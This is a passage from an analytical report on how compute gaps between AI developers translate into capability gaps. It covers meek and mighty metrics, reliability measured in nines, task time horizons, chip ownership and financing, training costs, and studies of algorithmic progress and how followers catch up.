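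For metrics without an upper bound, the dividing line is log log *C*. The logarithm of the faster developer's compute is *t* log *b* + log *C*₀, and the slower developer's is *t* log *a* + log *C*₀. The difference between these grows every year, but their ratio settles down to log *b* / log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, which is about 0.66 in the example if the logs are natural. A metric equal to log log *C* therefore ends with a fixed gap. One that grows more slowly, so that *P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0, is meek, and any other is mighty. (The theorem also requires that the slope of *P* against log log *C* eventually moves in only one direction.)

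Log log *C* grows extremely slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.2 between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ operations. Few useful measures that grow without limit will grow more slowly than that, so in practice the question is nearly always whether what people value has a ceiling.

### Counting nines

The same ability often has both a meek and a mighty measure. Suppose a correct answer requires *T* tokens in a row to be right, and treat the tokens as independent. If *L* now stands for the reducible loss alone, the probability of getting each one right is about *e*^(−*L*), so accuracy is *e*^(−*LT*). When errors are rare, the error rate *ε* is close to *LT*, and

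log(1/*ε*) ≈ *α* log *C* − log(*AT*)

In base 10, the left-hand side is the number of nines in a model's reliability, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores two and one that is right 99.9% of the time scores three. This number rises linearly with log compute and has no upper limit, while accuracy flattens out below 100%.

The table tracks the two developers who started with $1,000 each. Answering a question correctly requires getting ten tokens right, and the lag is how far behind the fixed-budget developer is.

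| | Year 3.3 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in loss | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gap in accuracy, ten-token answers | 10 points | 51 points | 11 points |
| Ratio of error rates per token | 1.9 | 7.2 | 52 |
| Lead in nines, per token | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Lag | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |

The gap in loss closes over time, but the lead in nines (90% is one nine, 99% is two) grows by 0.086 every year indefinitely. The gap in accuracy also closes eventually, but not within ten years. It is small at year 3.3 because neither developer can answer many of these questions. By year ten, the fixed-budget developer gets 36% right and the other gets 87%.

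The lag widens by almost half a year each year, because the fixed-budget developer repeats the other's progress at about half the speed. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably widen too. Fogelson and colleagues cite work finding that the general ability behind such an index is roughly linear in log compute. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a developer moving at half that pace would fall behind by about 7 points a year. That estimate is loose, because non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which suggests that part of the faster rise comes from a new method and not simply from more compute.

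### Longer tasks

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. Models trained on very different budgets will eventually seem alike to the first engineer, because no agent can be more than 100% accurate, but the second will keep noticing a difference.

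The arithmetic comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The longest task with a success rate of *s* is then about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99% of its steps right can complete a 69-step task half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step task half the time. A difference of less than one percentage point on short questions therefore becomes a tenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

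Real models do not make independent mistakes, so Sinha and colleagues measured long tasks directly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then had it look up one word at a time and keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. The best of this group, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when it had to answer without reasoning first. Models also became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors. Making a model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering did.

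Reasoning models could also do far more steps in one go. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 completed over 100, though it was released seven months before GPT-5. These gaps are much wider than performance on short questions would suggest. Training compute does not explain all of the difference, because reasoning alone took DeepSeek from fewer than four steps with V3 to over 100 with R1.

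*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides evidence that more compute lets models complete longer tasks. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Because a developer uses much the same training methods across a family, these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of compute. Plotted on logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly straight lines, with similar slopes for both families. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This supports a power law, but the data cover only two families, many of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top.

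Multiples of a time horizon are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take a person 2. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A follower whose horizon is a tenth of the leader's may be very close behind or far behind, depending on how long the two horizons are.

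### How long convergence takes

Fogelson and colleagues apply their distinction to METR's results. They assume that the frontier's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, and compare the frontier with a developer whose training budget stays at GPT-4's level from March 2023 onwards and who improves only through better hardware and algorithms. With slightly different growth rates from the first paper's, that developer follows the frontier's path at 55% of its speed.

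With their constants, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks between the frontier model and the fixed-budget developer's model peaks at about 47 percentage points around the end of 2027. By early 2033 it shrinks to 8 points, and a firm with only four-hour tasks to automate would have little reason to pay for the better model. At that same date, the frontier model's time horizon would be about 14,000 hours of human work, or roughly seven working years, while the fixed-budget model's would be 67 hours.

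Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylized and do not offer them as forecasts. The seven-month doubling comes from data for 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes. METR's revised set has 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that progress is "getting harder to measure". A horizon of thousands of hours is far longer than anything METR has tested.

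Still, the timing matters for a forecast of five to ten years. On a meek metric, the gap usually widens before it narrows, so the next few years can look like a mighty world. Firms can also use that period to lock in customers, and may then keep their position after they lose their technical lead.

### When only first place pays

Chess clearly separates ability from reward. In a common model of games without draws, each player *i* has a strength *γᵢ*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is *γᵢ* / (*γᵢ* + *γⱼ*). An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, rescaled. Studies of several board games have found that Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so strength is a power law in compute.

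Suppose one chess program is 1,000 times as strong as the human champion and another is 100,000 times as strong. The first beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the second 99.999%, a difference no human opponent would notice. But when the two programs play each other, the stronger one wins 99% of the games. A program running on a cheap phone is enough to beat a grandmaster, but not to win a tournament against other programs.

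Many commercial uses of AI resemble the tournament. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit, and litigation, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. Fogelson and colleagues add a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. They call such rewards positional, and the definitions of meek and mighty do not apply to them because the reward also depends on rivals' scores. If luck plays no part in the scores, the developer with the most compute wins every time, even if the metric is meek and the margin negligible. But if luck affects the result, a shrinking margin gives the smaller developer a chance.

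In security, whether a compute lead lasts depends on the task. Reliably helping someone exploit a known software flaw takes a fixed level of capability, which developers with smaller budgets will eventually be able to reach. Restricting a rival's compute would only delay this. But in the race to find new flaws, a model's value depends on how it compares with rival models, so the better model keeps its value.

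### If the leaders' compute stops racing ahead

Every result so far depends on one developer's compute growing faster than another's, but the largest budgets cannot keep growing as they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold each year, a single run would cost over $260 billion after five years and about $138 trillion after ten, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

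Growth in training compute could slow well before money runs out. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, and that runs will reach a sensible maximum length of about nine months by around 2027. The top labs have also increased their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI compute has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become much harder within a few years.

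If the leaders' budgets stopped growing faster than everyone else's, gaps on meek metrics would still close. A lead in nines would stop growing but would not shrink, because the ratio of the developers' compute would stay constant. Smaller developers could catch up on a mighty metric only if their compute grew faster than the leaders'. In a milder slowdown, the leaders' compute would grow as a higher power of time instead of exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues prove that exactly the same metrics are meek in that case, though convergence takes longer.

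A slowdown would also hurt the followers if their better algorithms come from the leaders' experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve in proportion to growth in experimental compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they expect a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up algorithmic work without more hardware. The meek-models calculation gives everyone a 2.8-fold algorithmic improvement each year, whatever the leaders spend.

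Developers may not all benefit equally from that improvement, because leading labs can keep techniques secret and some advances help large training runs more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues reply that gaps on meek metrics will still close in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but this could take a long time. If algorithms improved 2.8-fold each year for the leader but only 1.4-fold for smaller developers, the loss gap in the $1,000 example would peak at about 0.40 instead of 0.20, and it would still be about 0.29 in year ten.

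## Who pays for and owns the computing hardware

The scaling models show what follows if some developers' compute grows faster than others'. Checking whether it does requires counting chips, but the companies that own them rarely publish totals. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips were sold from the revenue that chip companies report, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases.

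Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of all the compute that chip companies had sold. Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and also buys Nvidia's.

These figures are approximate. They leave out chips smuggled into China, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a company with chips it controls even if outside investors own a share. The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit because it measures how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, while running a model also depends heavily on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

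### Owning chips, using them and controlling them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's ownership figures list those chips under the cloud companies. Google and Meta own their chips, but their AI labs get only some of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

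| Developer | Compute used, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100 chips, which is close to the estimate based on power. The Anthropic estimate relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own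 investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combines one disclosure with several guesses. Of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, so

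DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. Epoch AI describes its similar guess for Meta as "vibe-sy". Nobody outside these companies can say whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, though Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

Control of computing hardware depends on contracts and can differ from both ownership and use. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up three years of payments for chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. But either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a clause in SpaceX's filing that Willison quoted. Further deals have since raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Their initial periods, during which neither side can cancel, end in early 2027. After that, SpaceX could take back a large part of its competitor Anthropic's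 computing capacity within three months, but it would lose rent that Anthropic expects to reach $3.1 billion a month.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, using compute that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI cannot redirect that hardware to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue.

### Where the money comes from

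AI labs rent computing capacity mainly because building it costs so much relative to their revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost roughly $70 billion to build, several times its annual revenue.

The hyperscalers do most of the building. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for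 five companies. Not all of this buys AI hardware. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because capacity it had arranged through other firms was arriving late.

The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) that the same five hyperscalers that own most of the chips have made even larger commitments for later years, totaling over $3 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta accounts for over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's total is rent on data centers whose leases have not yet begun, payable over as long as 30 years.

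In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

A lab with much less money can still get hardware if a richer company agrees to cover some of the lenders' losses. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders came to provide nearly all of that sum. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers remaining losses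 on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Five developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build sites that a cloud company, Fluidstack, will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack defaults.

The interest rates show roughly what such a guarantee is worth. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest block of debt that Broadcom supports, which is $24 billion, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not support. Some of the difference reflects the order of repayment, because the lenders without Broadcom's support are repaid last, so the guarantee saves at most about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the leading labs' growth. That seems right for a lab with fast-growing revenue and a supplier that wants to sell it chips, but we can infer little from it about a newcomer that has neither.

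### What one training run costs

Published estimates of training costs usually come from a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a real run achieves. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. On chips that can do 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run would take 2.2 million chip-hours and cost $4.4 million. DeepSeek reported a little over $5 million. Plausible values for utilisation and price give anything from about $2 million to $11 million, so estimates for companies that disclose less should have wide margins of error.

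The most expensive known training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4's did, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. This is consistent with the International AI Safety Report's figure of about $500 million. Both figures are far below the billions that Konwinski cites for a new frontier model, mainly because the final training run is a small part of the work.

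*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In 2025, R&D compute spending rose to about $8 billion. If final runs still accounted for a tenth of that, they cost around $800 million.

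This split matters for developers trying to catch up, because a follower that can learn from a leader which ideas work should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. Denain and Wu tested this on two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs, which fits the idea. Z.ai spent 12.3% of $216 million, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this understates the share because the research total still includes the experiments for those models. Three companies are too few to establish how much followers save.

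### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and rivals

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows in unusual detail how a lab depends on cloud owners, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the payments in both directions. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion more in stages as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. The agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, alongside Anthropic's commitment to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (*Anthropic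 IPO Preview*).

Anthropic owes its suppliers far more than they have invested in the company. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, according to its amended filing of November 2026. That includes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, spread over seven to ten years. Anthropic owes these even if it doesn't use the capacity, although it can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver.

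All three suppliers compete with Anthropic and also buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce the risk, Anthropic built software that moves work between different makes of chip. It is also arranging its own data centers, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Even so, it has agreed to buy more Google TPUs for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

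Competition authorities examined earlier versions of these ties, before the 2026 contracts. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and some rights of consultation and control, and the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, restrict other developers' access to compute and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none met the legal test for a merger review, which left open whether they harm competition.

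So far, these ties have done more to create rival labs than to deprive them of hardware. Google has helped fund Anthropic, a direct competitor to its own DeepMind, presumably because it profits from Anthropic's success by renting it computing capacity, designing chips it uses and owning shares in it. OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft alone in 2024, now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Models can evidently compete even when very few companies own the hardware, as long as those companies find it more profitable to rent out their chips than to keep them. A severe chip shortage would test whether they still do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even record spending was not meeting demand.

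### How much of the world's compute is left

The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the developers' share was close to half.

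Companies use the remaining compute to choose posts and advertisements on social networks, generate images and video, support research in biology and robotics, and run the models of smaller developers. Some of it runs open-weight models, which the hyperscalers offer on their clouds alongside closed ones. An agent deployer can therefore avoid depending on a closed lab but still depend on Amazon or Microsoft for hardware.

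How long the leading labs can keep outgrowing the world's supply depends on how fast they absorb the rest. If their compute multiplies by *g* each year and the world's by *G*, their share of the total after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ (*g* / *G*)^*t*

OpenAI and Anthropic together started with just under 20% of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so they reach 80% in a little under five years. In Epoch's later data, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's compute grew at that rate instead, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years.

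They will probably slow down before then. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta earn a great deal from the chips that select their advertisements. The labs can buy out other users, as Anthropic did at SpaceX's data center, but each purchase is likely to cost more as less capacity remains.

Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, perhaps 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, unless the whole industry speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Even just doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of current world GDP. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Steady spending would still add chips every year,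 and each generation would be better than the last.

Smaller developers would gain from this limit only if the leaders' share stopped growing early enough to leave chips for them, and if they could pay for those chips. Two labs can run out of room to grow only by taking most of the world's compute, which would itself be an extreme form of concentration. Slower growth also means that a follower takes longer to reach the leader's present level of compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's raw compute needs 20 months if both grow fourfold a year, but 30 months if both grow 2.5-fold.

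### Compute and commercial success

Having more hardware has not reliably put a company ahead. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, and SpaceX had spare chips. Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet its revenue grew much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, to an annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales of its models through other companies' clouds, while OpenAI has counted only its own share or nothing.

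Where compute and success go together, it is hard to tell which came first. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute then rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. East Wind's loop of revenue, capital and better models would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if a lab found a popular product and then rented enough chips to serve its customers. In that case, the spending would be a result of past success and would not lead to more.

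Anthropic also has to pay for its capacity for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the earlier example, the $2 running cost set a floor on prices in a price war because a developer could avoid that cost by selling less. A lab that has already committed to paying for its chips saves almost nothing by leaving them idle, so if demand falls short, it has reason to sell for much less than $2.

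## Statistical studies of what makes a model good: scale, shared methods and secrets

Meta and SpaceX had plenty of chips and still trailed the leading labs. For the spread of AI, it matters more whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it better. Several Chinese labs are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

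### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how far differences in test scores came from compute, from methods that all developers shared, and from methods particular to one developer. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They fitted the equation

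ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

where *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing and *C* is its training compute. The release period contributes *δ*, the developer contributes *ν*, and *ε* is whatever remains for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.

Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, the fitted *β*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score in the data, 84.6%. A model with a tenth of its compute and equally good methods would score about 71%.

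The formula 10^(effect/*β*) converts any other effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. By this measure, shared methods improved enough that a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first of the study's three periods (up to September 2023) as in the last (from July 2024). All of that gain appears between the first and second periods, so it is hard to turn into a yearly rate.

Developers differ much more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as much. An advantage that large would easily make up for having a tenth of the compute, but the biggest efficiency gains come from small models. For OpenAI the estimate is about tenfold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to over 500, which is too wide to show whether OpenAI has a secret at all. Models from the same company also vary a great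 deal. Even after accounting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance of frontier models to compute: 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. Methods matter more far below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

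The 50-fold figure compares Google's Flan UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training it on the larger model's outputs, so the saving leaves out what went into making the larger model. The figure is a fair measure of what a small model can do when a larger one already exists to derive it from.

### A doubtful number at the top

The finding about the frontier depends heavily on GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not said how much compute it used. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The cost formula applied earlier to DeepSeek-V3 puts such a run at around $6 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024. GPT-4.5 probably used at most a tenth of the estimated compute. The finding would still hold if it used a tenth and *β* stayed the same, because compute would still account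 for 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds since Llama 2.

The case for compute is weaker in the study's own check, which drops the outside estimates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute is again the largest contributor. But the check gives V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the result of the usual formula when it counts every weight. Counting only the weights used for each token gives about 3 × 10²⁴, four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With that figure and the same *β*, compute would explain about 0.5 points of a 1.8-point rise, and better methods would explain the rest. The overcount also means that DeepSeek's efficiency is probably well above 2.3.

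The data also stop just as the way of making frontier models was changing. Mertens and colleagues exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they could not count the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, scale explains less of frontier progress but remains the largest factor. GPT-4.5 is a questionable choice of frontier model in any case. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine 38 benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scored below both o1 and the smaller o1-mini. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Post-training also needs compute, but a regression on pre-training compute does not include it.

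Results were similar on a second benchmark, of competition mathematics. Compute explained about three quarters of frontier performance, and shared methods gave an 11-fold gain. The broad pattern is believable, but the figure of 80 to 90% depends on a handful of models at the top, so it is much less certain than one would expect from a sample of 809 models.

### Why one invention can help a large developer more

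The regression assumes that a shared method multiplies everybody's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models of different designs. Some were LSTMs, a design common before 2017 that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Others were Transformers, which can look back at every earlier token directly and which underlie nearly all of today's language models. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million weights. For each design, the researchers measured how the reducible loss fell as compute rose:

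LSTM: loss ∝ *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss ∝ *C*^(−0.093)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 14% with an LSTM and by 19% with a Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. So if one developer has ten times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the first developer's advantage, measured in LSTM compute, grows from tenfold to about 24-fold.

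The gains from most other inventions did not grow with the computing budget. Undoing four later refinements of the Transformer hardly changed the slope of the scaling curve, and all the smaller improvements in the experiments together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The other exception was the Chinchilla study's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. It replaced an OpenAI rule that had made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues find that training had become 3,360 times as efficient as with LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

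The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised this weakness in an earlier version. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860.

This hurts a follower more the further behind it is. Each tenfold reduction in compute divides the gain from the Transformer by about 2.4. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute therefore gets about 40% of their gain, while a university group with a millionth gets about a 200th. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the result as yearly progress of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Those rates are close to the unequal ones tried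 earlier in the meek-models calculation, which made the gap in loss close much more slowly.

Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on them. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Anyone can download the public collections, so better public data should help followers. But OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on private data and practice environments for reinforcement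 learning, and Forethought thinks reinforcement learning itself probably works better at larger scale, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

The advantage of scale may also reflect which methods researchers looked for, rather than anything inherent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a small run, and a lab short of compute could not have tested methods that help only in a large run. If compute stopped growing, research might turn towards small runs, as it already has to some extent in universities. This reading of the history is plausible and would be good news for followers, but Cunningham and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. They also call the evidence for the scale bias conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments on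 such small models.

### Inventing and copying on a tenth of the budget

A developer short of compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders use, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI points out that each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A tenfold gap does not shrink if both become twice as efficient.

DeepSeek is the best example of a lab inventing new methods with limited resources. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already read. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) lists it among the few recent changes to model architecture that large labs have adopted. DeepSeek also devised GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute because it grades each answer against other answers to the same question and doesn't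 need a second model to judge them. A lab with small training runs can take risks on such ideas because it loses less when a run fails.

However, the leaders can run more experiments and pay staff more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since an invention made at a rich lab did not necessarily depend on its wealth. Still, there is no evidence that followers invent fast enough to offset a tenfold shortage.

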